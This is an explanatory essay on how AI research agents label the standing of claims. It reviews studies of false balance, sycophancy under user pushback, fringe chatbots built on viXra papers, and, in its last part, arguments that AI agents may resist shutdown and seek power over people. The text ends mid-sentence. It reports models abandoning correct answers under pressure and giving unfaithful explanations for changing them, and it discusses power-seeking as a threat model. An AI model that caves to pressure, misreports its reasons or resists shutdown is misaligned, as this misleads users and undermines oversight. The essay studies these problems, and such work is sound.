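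"Objectivity" can mean following the evidence or staying neutral between the sides. The two often lead to the same answer on an open question, but not on a settled one. OpenAI's stated reason for restraint mostly concerns values. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company doesn't train models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, because that would leave the company "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This reason doesn't justify a model staying neutral on whether the climate is warming.

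### A settled question and an open one

Physics provides a clear example of each kind of question. Gravitational waves are ripples in space and time that Einstein's theory predicted and detectors have since measured. The fine-structure constant is a number, close to 1/137, that sets the strength of the electromagnetic force. Physicists can measure it, but no accepted theory predicts its value. These invented answers show how a model could get each question wrong or right:

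| | Do gravitational waves exist? | Does a deeper law explain the fine-structure constant? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | "Physicists remain divided. Many accept the waves, while others believe the detectors recorded something else." | "Yes. Physicists now agree that its value follows from the geometry of space." |
| Right | "Yes. Einstein's theory predicted them and detectors have recorded them many times. A few physicists dispute this, but specialists consider the question settled." | "Nobody knows yet. Experiments give the value, but no accepted theory predicts it. Some physicists hope to find one, and the formulas proposed so far are speculative." |

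The wrong answer about gravitational waves is false balance. The right answer still covers the dissenters, including how few they are. For the constant, the wrong answer is a manufactured consensus, but "Physicists are divided" would be misleading there too, because physicists broadly agree that nobody has explained it.

Both topics come from the experiment with fringe chatbots in *Large language models eroding science understanding*. The researchers used GPT-5.1 to build one chatbot for each topic. They gave each chatbot ten papers from viXra, an online archive of alternative theories, and told it to treat the papers as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream work. Choosing the papers took about ten hours per topic.

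The chatbot for the constant said that the constant's value can be derived from deeper principles, and two experts each gave this answer 1 out of 10. The other chatbot said that gravitational waves exist but are not ripples in space and time, and it scored 1 and 0. Ordinary ChatGPT scored 7 and 9 on the question about the waves. It described the constant's value as "not yet explained, but likely derivable" from a deeper theory, which one expert scored 6 and the other 10. The experts may have differed because of the word "likely", which makes an open question sound partly settled.

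The fringe chatbots were following instructions, so their behavior isn't evidence of how models normally treat fringe claims. The researchers expect ordinary models to reflect mainstream science most of the time, because it dominates technical material on the internet. A research agent whose search returns mostly fringe papers might do worse. Repeating the experiment without the instruction to trust the papers would show how much of the effect comes from the papers alone.

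### Answers to sceptical users

Models often adjust their answers to suit the user, so a sceptical user might get more false balance. Cheon tested this with three small open-weight models and questions about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. Some questions asked about an accepted fact, and others presented a common myth as the user's opinion. Cheon kept the content of each question the same but made the user neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical, and collected 135,000 answers.

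A judge scored the answers for false balance from 0 to 3 and found almost none, however sceptical the user was. Cheon then used a finer measure, the rate of phrases that assert the scientific consensus. The table shows how that rate changed on climate questions when the user was strongly sceptical instead of neutral. It also shows how accurately a linear classifier could use the model's activations to distinguish the two kinds of user (chance is 50%).

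| Model | Change in consensus assertion | Cheon's name for the response | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.119 | Reactive assertion | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.054 | Surface hedging | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | +0.002 | Non-response | 72% |

Llama asserted the consensus nearly three times as often to a strong sceptic. Qwen also asserted it more often, but in a softer tone. Mistral hardly changed, and Cheon calls its robustness accidental because its activations didn't clearly reflect the user's scepticism. A model that doesn't detect scepticism passes the same behavioural test as one that detects it and keeps to the evidence.

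The explanation for Mistral's behaviour is less certain than the behaviour itself. An accuracy of 72% is better than chance, and the reported margins of error imply that Cheon tested each classifier on only about 50 examples. Mistral also became more assertive over five increasingly sceptical messages, so its activations must carry some information about the user's attitude. Cheon tried to test the causal role of the activations in Llama by copying them from neutral conversations into sceptical ones, but the result was inconclusive.

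The most worrying result is that when the user was strongly sceptical, Llama asserted the consensus less often in its replies to vaccine myths (−0.050), although it did so more often in its replies to climate myths (+0.133). A test on climate myths alone would have missed this. Qwen showed no such reversal, so the problem isn't common to all models.

These scores measure how often certain phrases appear, and a reply can refute a myth well without writing "scientists agree". For Llama's climate answers, Cheon also had an independent judge compare pairs of replies, who found the reply to the sceptic more assertive in 63.6% of pairs. The same comparison for vaccine myths would show whether the replies really conceded more. The models are small and date from 2024 or earlier, so larger ones may respond differently.

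An AI should give a claim the same standing for every user, because a user's doubt is not evidence about vaccines or the climate. By that standard, Llama's extra assertiveness on climate is also a fault unless it comes with a fuller explanation.

### One-sided answers to debate questions

Research agents often leave out one side when they answer open questions. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial systems on 168 questions from ProCon, a website that presents both sides of public controversies. A language model labelled each statement in an answer as agreeing with the question's slant, disagreeing with it or neutral. An answer counted as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement on each side. A one-sided answer counted as overconfident if its tone was rated at the highest of five confidence levels.

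The results date from August 2025. The last column multiplies each agent's average number of statements by the share that were relevant to the question:

| Agent | One-sided | Overconfident | Relevant statements per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 55% | 15% | about 124 |
| YouChat | 63% | 20% | about 24 |
| Perplexity | 63% | 6% | about 7 |
| Gemini | 80% | 11% | about 3 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 95% | 0% | about 5 |

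A cautious tone doesn't prevent manufactured consensus. Copilot's answers were never overconfident, but almost all of them were one-sided, so a reader would have noticed some caution without learning what the other side thinks. Perplexity's ordinary search mode gave one-sided answers less often, but still to over 83% of the questions, and its tone was very confident in more than 90% of its answers.

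A single opposing sentence was enough to pass, so these figures may understate the imbalance. But an answer with only three relevant statements has little room for both sides, which may partly explain the results for Gemini and Copilot. Brevity can't explain GPT-5's results, since more than half of its very long reports left out one side entirely.

The wording of the questions probably explains more. Answering "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" means giving reasons on one side, and the agents tended to do so. When Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked GPT-5 Deep Research why bottled water should be banned, it produced a case for a ban. It produced a case against one when they asked why bottled water should not be banned, reporting that plastic bottle waste at one university rose by 8.5% after a ban. Either report would suit someone preparing for a debate, but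 someone still deciding would reach a different view depending on how they had phrased the question.

DeepTRACE doesn't check whether answers are correct, and its measure of one-sidedness would be harmful if applied to settled questions. If someone asked why gravitational waves don't exist, an answer that only corrected the mistake would count as one-sided, and adding a fringe argument would improve its score.

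### Measuring conflict between sources

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, look for disagreement claim by claim. A language model splits a report into separate claims and compares each claim with every source document, which may support it, contradict it or be irrelevant. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. One score is the share of claims in conflict. The other is the average, over all claims, of

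|D⁻| / (|D⁺| + |D⁻|)

where |D⁺| is the number of documents that support the claim and |D⁻| the number that contradict it. Lower is better for both scores.

Suppose a report claims that reed beds keep run-off out of lakes and cites the four field trials. Two support the claim and two contradict it, so the claim is in conflict and its ratio is 0.5. If the report instead says that reed beds reduced run-off in some trials and not in others, each trial supports part of the sentence. Liu and colleagues count partial support as support, so the claim no longer counts as in conflict, and the writer is rewarded for reporting the disagreement.

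The method can also reward false balance, because it gives every document equal weight. Suppose nine studies support the claim that fertiliser run-off causes blooms, and a leaflet from a fertiliser company denies it. The method counts this claim as in conflict, like the one about reed beds, although its ratio is only 0.1. The writer could remove the conflict by adding that "some sources disagree". Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest giving more weight to reliable sources.

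GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B wrote three-paragraph reports on 100 topics with conflicting documents, and 51% to 54% of the claims were in conflict. Asking for caution and balance lowered this share by less than two percentage points. More detailed instructions to attribute claims and point out conflicts raised it to 56% for Qwen3-32B.

The scores don't mean that the reports manufactured a consensus in half their claims, because the method may count a fairly presented disagreement as a conflict. For example, it may split "One study found a reduction, but another found none" into two claims and count both as in conflict. Liu and colleagues think this may be why the detailed instructions didn't help more. The average ratios, between 0.14 and 0.19, also imply that the typical claim in conflict had more documents for it than against it.

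Sometimes a writer should resolve a conflict by narrowing the claim rather than presenting an opposing view. Liu and colleagues asked Perplexity whether everyone should get vaccinated, and it replied that this was strongly recommended, without mentioning exceptions such as severe allergies. The answer should have included those exceptions, but they don't make vaccine safety contested. Saying "experts disagree about vaccination" would replace the overstatement with false balance.

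### When the minority is right

A writer who accurately reports what most experts think will sometimes report a view that turns out to be wrong. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move, and most geologists rejected the idea until evidence from the sea floor persuaded them in the 1960s. A minority had defended it for decades, pointing to matching rocks and fossils on either side of the Atlantic.

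A careful writer in 1930 could have described the dispute over continental drift accurately without predicting its outcome. Most geologists rejected the idea, some specialists defended it because of evidence from rocks and fossils, and nobody had a convincing explanation of what could move a continent. From those three facts, readers could have seen what kind of discovery might change the majority's mind. The writer would have manufactured a consensus by saying that geologists agreed the continents were fixed, or created false balance by saying that they were evenly divided.

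The fact that dissenting specialists are sometimes right doesn't justify giving every minority equal space. Suppose that small groups of specialists dissent on 100 questions and prove right on five. A writer who presents all 100 as evenly divided misrepresents expert opinion every time, and makes the weaker side look too strong on the other 95. Reporting roughly how many specialists dissent, and why, is accurate in all 100 cases.

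Models may find this difficult if they judge a claim by counting documents. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues told models which of their sources conflicted and let them answer multiple-choice questions again. This helped overall, raising Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 85% to 89%. But one model first answered correctly that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum, not chewing it, then switched to the wrong answer because several authoritative-looking documents said chewing was illegal too. Those documents might all have copied the same mistake, in which case counting them separately would make the evidence look stronger than it was.

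People who promote fringe theories can also point out that they may be proved right one day. *Large language models eroding science understanding* anticipates this objection from viXra's authors and replies that its argument doesn't depend on who is eventually right. Labels don't depend on that either, because they describe a claim's standing at a given date.

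## Whether labels hold under rewording and pushback

Suppose a model labels the claim that reed beds keep run-off out of lakes "contested" when a user asks whether it is true, but "established" when the user asks why it is true. The evidence is the same in both cases, so the labels differ because of the phrasing, and a user who asks only once can't notice this.

Researchers can test whether labels hold under rewording by putting the same claim to a model in several wordings and counting how often the label changes. To test pushback, they can have a user object to the label and record whether the model changes it.

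### The same claim in other words

Suppose researchers write ten wordings of each of 50 claims and compare the label for the first wording with the labels for the other nine. If the label differs in 90 of the 450 comparisons, the rate of change is 20%.

Some of that 20% may be random, so the researchers also need to test the original wording more than once. They must also keep the claim itself the same, which is hard because even a small rewording can change it. "Reed beds can reduce run-off" is a weaker claim than "Reed beds reduce run-off", so a model could reasonably give it a stronger label.

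For a test of this kind on moral verdicts, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, blamed the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or asked for more information. Another model rewrote the posts, and two people who checked 100 of the rewrites agreed that all of them kept the core conflict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also varied the instructions:

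| What changed | Verdicts that differed |
|---|---|
| A small edit, such as an irrelevant extra sentence | 7.5% |
| A remark meant to sway the verdict | 10.8% |
| The point of view of the story | 24.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict instead of after it | 22.8% |
| Same instructions, moved to a separate system message | 22.5% |
| No request for a verdict | 55.0% |

They attribute the effect of small edits to chance, because the models were inconsistent on about 8% of the posts even without an edit. But that 8% includes every post on which the three repeats didn't all match. Usually two of the three agreed, so a single repeat would have differed from the majority on only about 3% of posts. The small edits may therefore have had a real effect.

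The larger figures probably overstate the problem. The prompts were tailored to how each story was told, which may explain part of the effect of changing the point of view. The sample used to test different instructions included extra cases of shared or absent blame, which had the least stable verdicts.

Readers got little warning from the wording of the explanations. Retelling a story in the third person changed the tone most, adding about one booster, or removing about one hedge, per 1,200 words.

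### Asking for a straight answer

Users can also change the marks by asking for a firm answer. *Demands Are All You Need* (2026), an informal test that a high school student posted on LessWrong, asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 questions, each in three versions: plain, with an invitation to add caveats, and with a demand for a straight answer. GPT-4o-mini scored the hedging in each answer from 0 to 4.

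| Average hedging score | Invited caveats | Plain question | Demanded a straight answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions of opinion | 2.38 | 1.59 | 0.43 |
| Questions of fact | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

The forceful version included the words "No maybes, no qualifiers", so the models were partly obeying an instruction, but readers still lost information. With plain questions, answers about opinions scored 1.52 points higher than answers about facts. The demand for a straight answer reduced this gap to 0.43. Inviting caveats didn't help readers tell the two apart either, because it added hedges to both kinds of answer. When the student invited caveats, all three models hedged heavily about the number of continents.

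In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that eating meat is not ethical, then added that its flat answer had been misleading. The student collected only one answer per model for each version of a question and didn't check whether the answers were correct.

### Four kinds of pushback

Pushback is a user's objection to what a model said. Some objections give the model a reason to change a label and others don't, so a test has to keep them apart. Suppose a model has called the reed-bed claim "contested", and the user thinks it is established:

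| Kind of pushback | Example | What should happen to the label |
|---|---|---|
| Bare disagreement | "I don't think that's right." | No change |
| Claimed authority | "I'm a lake ecologist, and this is settled." | Little or no change without something to check |
| New argument | "Young reeds have few roots, so trials in newly planted beds would miss the effect." | Change if the argument is sound and applies to the trials |
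| New evidence | "Here are six larger trials, and all of them found a reduction." | Change to "established" if the trials are sound and specialists accept them |

A user who claims to be an ecologist is harder to answer about a status label than about an ordinary question, because a real ecologist's opinion is part of what the label describes. But one ecologist can't show that nearly all the others agree, and the model usually can't check the user's job. The claim that "everyone in the field accepts this" is a stronger challenge to the label, because it would help justify a change if it were true. The model should ask for a source, such as a survey of specialists or a recent review.

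### Measuring the right kind of change

Stability alone is no virtue. A model that never changed a label would pass both tests perfectly, but it would go on calling the reed-bed claim "contested" after a series of decisive trials. A good label should hold when the user merely disagrees, and move when the user supplies good evidence. The following measure captures both:

difference = rate of change after good evidence − rate of change after bare disagreement

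If one model changes its label 70% of the time after good evidence and 60% of the time after bare disagreement, the difference is 10 percentage points. If a second model's rates are 50% and 5%, the difference is 45 points. The second model keeps its label half the time after good evidence, but when it does change a label, the change is a much better sign that the user offered good evidence. If users offer good evidence and bare disagreement equally often, 46% of the first model's changes follow bare disagreement, compared with 9% of the second's.

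A model that never changes its labels scores zero on this measure, as does one that always changes them. The measure works only if the evidence justifies a different label and researchers count only changes to that label. They should also use the same claims for both rates and report each rate separately, because different pairs of rates, such as 95% and 50%, can give the same 45-point difference. They could also compare the effects of strong and weak new arguments, as *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) does for debates between language models.

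### Objections without evidence

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Recent experiments build on *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023). *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) reports that this study found sycophancy to be a general property of models trained on human ratings, and traced it partly to biases in those ratings. It also cites Laban and colleagues, who found that models reversed about 46% of their answers when asked "Are you sure?", and two 2025 studies, by Hong and colleagues and by Joshua Liu and colleagues, in which accuracy fell as users kept pressuring the model.

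*Jagged Judges* (2026), by researchers at Meta, is closer to a test of labels. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, judged texts, for example as safe or unsafe, or by how much a political answer hedged. They used either two labels or a five-point scale, on which only moves of two or more points counted as changes. The table gives the share of judgements that changed after one objection:

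| Objection | Two labels | Five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0% | 0.5% |
| Counterargument | 19.4% | 5.8% |
| Claimed expertise | 21.5% | 6.2% |
| Invented consensus among reviewers | 32.3% | 22.0% |

False reports that specialists agree had the largest effect on both scales. This is a bad sign for status labels, because specialist agreement is direct evidence that a claim is "established".

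When the researchers asked again without new information, the models changed only 2% to 9% of their judgements. Claude Opus 4.6 changed the fewest, at 2%, but it changed 44% under ten rounds of scripted objections. A model that gives consistent labels when nobody objects may therefore change them if a user keeps objecting.

These rates come from deliberately difficult texts. On an ordinary sample for one of the tasks, the rates under scripted objections were 5 to 13 points lower. The nine models changed their answers most often on texts they had disagreed about from the start, so labels for contested claims may well be the most likely to change under pushback.

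### When a supposed expert disagrees

*When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (Tang and Lin, 2026) tested claimed authority more directly. Five models answered 1,989 yes-or-no questions about medicine, science and law, each with an extract meant to contain the answer. Tang and Lin then told each model that another AI assistant had given the opposite answer, but gave no reasons for it. GPT-4o-mini abandoned 10.0% of its correct answers when the other assistant was anonymous and 16.9% when the prompt described it as a specialist.

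Tang and Lin also calculate when changing answers improves accuracy. If a is the share of answers that are correct at first, b the share of wrong answers that the model changes, and h the share of correct answers that it changes, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)b − ah

Accuracy rises only if b/h, the model's likelihood of changing a wrong answer relative to a correct one, is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is its starting accuracy. A model that starts with 90% correct must therefore be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong answer as a correct one. All five models lost accuracy when a supposed specialist disagreed, by 1.9 to 16.1 percentage points. Of four newer models that Tang and Lin tested on a smaller set, only Claude Opus 4.8 was selective enough about which answers it changed to avoid a loss.

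The "specialist" description affects models differently. Gemini 2.0 Flash changed its answers slightly less often when the other assistant was described as a specialist. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a small Qwen model abandoned 50% of its correct answers after simple disagreement but only 38% after an appeal to authority. Two tests that each use a different kind of objection could therefore rank the same models differently.

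Models respond to hedges about the specialist. When Tang and Lin added "but they may be wrong" to the description of the specialist, Claude Sonnet 4 changed 1.4% of its answers instead of 7.8%. They also told models to change an answer only if the extract supported the change. Across three commercial models, this reduced the number of correct answers that models abandoned from 171 to 76, but it helped less when the specialist gave an argument.

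### New arguments and new evidence

In *Who Flips?* (2026), Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues tested how models respond to arguments without open social pressure. They had models write arguments for wrong answers to multiple-choice exam questions, then showed these arguments to models that had answered correctly. With reasoning modes switched off, the seven models abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers. GPT-5.1 abandoned 23%.

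One-sentence arguments worked about as well as ten-sentence ones, with average rates of 48% and 50%, so many of the models may have been responding more to the presence of an argument than to its details. The prompt also said that the reasoning "supports another choice as correct", which is itself a form of disagreement. Every argument supported a wrong answer, so a model that ignored all of them would have had a perfect score, and the experiment can't show whether a model recognises a good argument.

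Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured responses to both pressure and evidence. When one of four small open models answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?" When it answered wrongly, the researchers gave it a reference note with relevant evidence. Subtracting the first rate from the second gives a rough version of the difference measure:

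| Model | Abandoned a correct answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer after evidence | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | −9.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | −9.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | +9.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | +36.6 |

Both Llama models changed right answers to wrong ones under pressure more often than they corrected wrong answers when given evidence. The comparison is somewhat unfair to all four models because the two rates come from different questions. The questions the models got wrong at first were probably harder, and only the right answer counted as a correction, while a switch to any wrong answer counted against the model. The user also named a wrong answer when pushing back, rather than only disagreeing.

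The same evidence had less effect when it came from the user. Adding "I think" to the start of a note reduced the correction rate by 7 to 15 points. Some caution about a user's unsourced claim is reasonable, but a research agent could look the claim up before labeling it.

Ma and colleagues also show why training for stability alone is risky. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to keep its correct answers under pressure on a set of fact-checking questions. The rate at which it gave in fell by 33 points, but the rate at which it corrected its mistakes after being shown evidence fell by 54 points. Judged only on resistance to pressure, the model would have appeared to improve.

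Training on both behaviours together worked better in some cases. On questions about people and works, it made the same model give in 47 points less often and correct its mistakes 14 points more often. Qwen3 8B was already fairly resistant, and the combined training improved both behaviours on only one of the four question sets.

### Softened claims and polite replies

When challenged, a model can keep its answer but mark it as less certain. Counting changed answers misses this, so Alnasser and colleagues sorted replies into four groups. They sent 14 models objections that contained no evidence, such as "That's baseless" and "You're not qualified to advise on this". The models kept their original claim in 65% of 32,340 replies, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it in 1.5%.

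The 18% is the most relevant figure for marks, but it's unreliable. Another model sorted the replies, and when two people had put a reply in the same group, the model agreed with them only 45% of the time. Agreement rose to 85% when kept and softened claims were counted as one group and dropped and replaced claims as another.

An apology also doesn't reliably show that the model has changed its position. About a third of the replies contained an apology, and 59% of those kept the original claim. A user who reads "You're right, I apologise" may think the model has corrected a mistake when it has kept the same claim.

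A model's expressed confidence may fall before its answer changes. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) had models rate their confidence from 0 to 5 during several rounds of persuasion. The ratings fell gradually in conversations where the model eventually changed its answer and stayed high where it didn't. But asking for a rating made models easier to persuade in 12 of 18 combinations of model and question set, so a test that asks for labels might affect how stable the labels are.

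A model may not give the real reason for changing its answer. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) examined the explanations models gave after harmful answer changes. When experts had supposedly disagreed, 76% of the explanations were after-the-fact arguments about the question itself, and under 1% were faithful accounts of the change. If a model changes "established" to "contested" after an objection and adds a plausible reason, the user should check whether that reason comes from a source.

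### From answers to labels

None of the eleven studies from 2026 discussed here asked a model to label claims as established, contested or speculative. Six tested only whether answers changed. The other five came closer to marks:

- *Jagged Judges* tested labels for other texts.
- *Demands Are All You Need* measured hedges.
- Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested verdicts and counted hedges and boosters in the explanations.
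- Alnasser and colleagues recorded softened claims.
- *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* recorded stated confidence.

The designs carry over to status labels, as does the warning that a model can change its output without new evidence, but the rates don't. Labels could be less stable than answers, because changing "established" to "contested" lets a model please the user without saying anything obviously false. They could also be more stable if the model bases them on documents it has just read.

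Tang and Lin's calculation applies here too, except that with three labels, a model that changes a wrong label may pick the other wrong one. In the invented example of 90 claims, the model labelled 57% correctly. With only two labels, it would need to change wrong labels at least 1.3 times as often as correct ones to avoid losing accuracy. With three labels, if half of the wrong labels it changed became correct, it would need to change wrong labels at least 2.6 times as often.

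## Labelling conceptual claims and arguments

A research report might tell a council that it owes future generations a clean lake. No trial could test this claim, and no panel has graded it the way medical panels grade treatments. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call a question conceptual if nobody has access to a correct answer or a widely accepted method for finding one, but people can still make progress by debating arguments. Many questions about ethics, free will and consciousness are conceptual, as are many in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to.

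Labels are still possible here, but they have to describe how well arguments support a claim.

### What supports a conceptual claim

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Consider this argument: "The council should consider the interests of anything that can feel pain. Trout can feel pain. So the council should consider the interests of trout." Anyone can check that it is valid, but people dispute both premises, so it can't establish its conclusion. A report that calls the argument "valid" without discussing the premises may sound as if it endorses the conclusion.

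A claim gains support when several arguments lead to it independently, but arguments that share a doubtful premise can all fail together. It also gains support when able critics have tried to refute it and failed, but a claim that nobody has tried to refute gains none. A mathematical proof of part of the claim settles what follows from the stated assumptions, but people may still disagree about whether those assumptions fit the real world or whether a formal definition of, say, "power" captures the ordinary idea.

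The force of an objection also depends on the exact claim it targets. Cooper and colleagues give the example of utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most total well-being. One objection is that the theory breaks down when total well-being is infinite. This is hard to answer, but it matters little to someone who defends the theory only for finite cases. Another objection is that the theory recommends acts that seem clearly wrong. This is more central, but it relies on intuitions that a utilitarian may reject.

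Cooper and colleagues observe that few major philosophical debates have been settled, although both sides often agree on which arguments are important. A report that labelled only philosophical conclusions would therefore mark nearly all of them "contested". Those labels would be correct, but they wouldn't help readers tell a strong position from a weak one. Labelling the individual steps of an argument can be more useful, if people can agree on how good the steps are.

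There is some evidence that people can agree on how strong a conceptual argument is. Up to six raters independently scored 52 critiques of philosophical and other positions, then discussed their scores for seven or eight hours, after which only three large disagreements remained. In one case, raters agreed closely on the strength of a critique even though they held opposite views about its conclusion. But the raters were a small group who knew each other's work, so philosophers in general might agree less.

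### From useful goals to power-seeking AI

The argument that advanced AI may seek power over people combines conceptual claims, a theorem and forecasts. It starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that some things are useful for achieving almost any goal. A robot sent to fetch coffee and a robot sent to clean windows will both fail if someone switches them off, so both have a reason to stay on. Money, information and other forms of power are useful in the same way.

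Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often treat as one:

- Power would help agents achieve many different goals.
- Many intelligent agents would probably pursue power.
- Many would probably pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Each claim is harder to support than the one before. Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it because he also cares about other people and the law. Getting from the first claim to the third requires showing that AI agents would lack comparable restraints. A research agent that cites support for the first claim and concludes the third has overstated what its sources support, even if it uses the phrase "instrumental convergence" throughout.

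Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the idea. Tarsney calls a goal convergent if an agent with randomly chosen final goals would more likely than not pursue it. Power meets this definition in a sense, but this may not help much in predicting behaviour, because options can't always be ranked by power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, one option might bring money and another political office. An agent's behaviour is easier to predict if it has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. Tarsney also assumes that agents maximise expected utility, meaning that they always choose the option with the best average outcome by their own standards. Tarsney acknowledges that this is a substantial assumption.

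### What the theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of the argument into mathematics. Their agents move between a finite number of states, such as positions in a maze, and each state carries a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing moves, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. The power of a state s is

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

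Here V*(s) is the total reward that an optimal policy would collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer affect. E is the average over possible sets of rewards. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. The first factor keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average reward. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has a power of 2/3, because the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3. Having more options gives the agent more power.

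Turner and colleagues then proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions, the rules that assign rewards to states. They count reward functions by assigning any given list of rewards to the states in every possible order. In one of their examples, the agent can settle permanently in any of four states, one of which is shutdown. If the rewards all differ, shutdown has the highest of the four in exactly a quarter of the orders. Avoiding shutdown is therefore optimal in at least three-quarters of the orders for an agent that maximises its long-run average reward.

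The original theorem guaranteed only half. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a sequel by Turner and Tadepalli, proved the three-quarters figure. The share can be much higher when more outcomes are reachable. In the video game *Pac-Man*, a player who survives can reach thousands of outcomes, and the sequel suggests that perhaps one reward function in a million makes dying immediately optimal.

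In their 2019 paper, Turner and colleagues write that they "prove" the results about options, but only "conjecture" that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They also say that the results apply only to optimal policies in finite environments, though they expect the main conclusions to generalise. A summary that replaced "conjecture" with "show" would present as established the claim that matters most to people worried about AI.

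### What the theorem leaves open

A trained AI system rarely has an optimal policy, and its developers don't choose its rewards at random. Turner now thinks it is misguided to consider optimal policies at all when predicting how trained systems will behave, and says that dismissing a critic who made this point earlier was a serious error. Turner still finds the theorems interesting and thinks the sequel, which covers many agents that aren't optimal, is more likely to apply to realistic ones.

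Turner and other critics also doubt that counting possibilities can predict what training produces. The great majority of mathematical functions that fit a set of training examples fail on new ones. Someone who relied on counting alone would therefore expect neural networks to only memorise their training examples, but in practice they often generalise well.

Thorstad raises three objections to using the theorem in the argument for catastrophe. The theorem concerns avoiding shutdown, which is different from seeking to disempower humanity. An AI might resist being switched off so that it can keep saving whales.

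In his second objection, Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it might spend its time counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that entering it is optimal for most reward functions, so developers would have an easy way to make agents harmless. Someone might reply that a clever agent would see that Dreamland is effectively shutdown, but that would make the number of states a poor guide to what agents do, and the original argument relied on counting them.

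The third objection is that an agent acts on its own values. If it values shutdown more than any other outcome it could reach, it will shut down, even if most reorderings of its values would lead it to do something else. Defenders can answer that nobody knows which values training will produce, so the reorderings show what could easily have happened. This answer works only if training is roughly as likely to produce one ordering as another. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some reward functions are more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify good ones.

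### A label for each step

The steps have different standing:

| Step | What supports it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| In the models that the theorem covers, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions | A proof | Established |
| Power helps agents achieve most goals | Informal argument, and formal results under various assumptions | Contested |
| The theorem is a good guide to how trained AI systems behave | Extrapolation from optimal policies | Contested |
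| Capable AI agents will seek enough power to disempower humanity | Informal arguments about goals and training | Contested |
| They will do so by 2070 | A forecast that depends on the previous step and on future technology | Speculative and contested |

These labels are judgements, and a specialist might change some of them. Three steps have the same label, so readers also need the middle column and a few words about the dispute. On the second step, Tarsney defends a weak version, while Gallow, another philosopher, accepts that some goals are convergent but doubts that power is one of them. On the fourth, the dispute is about how training shapes an AI's goals. Thorstad thinks that language models understand human values too well to misread instructions disastrously. To illustrate this, he asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused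 on moral grounds. The reply suggests that the model can identify the problem, but it's weak evidence of what a more capable agent would do.

A single label for the whole argument would mislead readers whichever word the writer chose. "Established" would extend the certainty of a proof to a forecast. "Speculative" would hide the proof, and might lead readers to think that nobody has examined the question carefully. "Contested" is accurate for the conclusion, but readers might infer that mathematicians dispute the theorem. A short passage can avoid all three problems:

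> Turner and colleagues proved that avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions in certain simplified models. Whether the result is a good guide to trained AI systems is contested, because training rarely produces optimal policies. Whether such systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity is also contested, and predictions of when this might happen are speculative.

### Six plausible premises

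The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a fuller version of the argument. As Thorstad reports it, Carlsmith holds that by 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Building agents with the right goals will be much harder than building ones with the wrong goals that still look attractive to use.
4. Some agents with the wrong goals will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
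5. This will grow until humanity is fully disempowered.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe.

The premises need different kinds of support. The first depends on technology, while the sixth depends partly on values, since some philosophers deny that a future without humanity would be a catastrophe.

A reader might find every premise likely and still have good reason to doubt that all six are true. The probability of all six is

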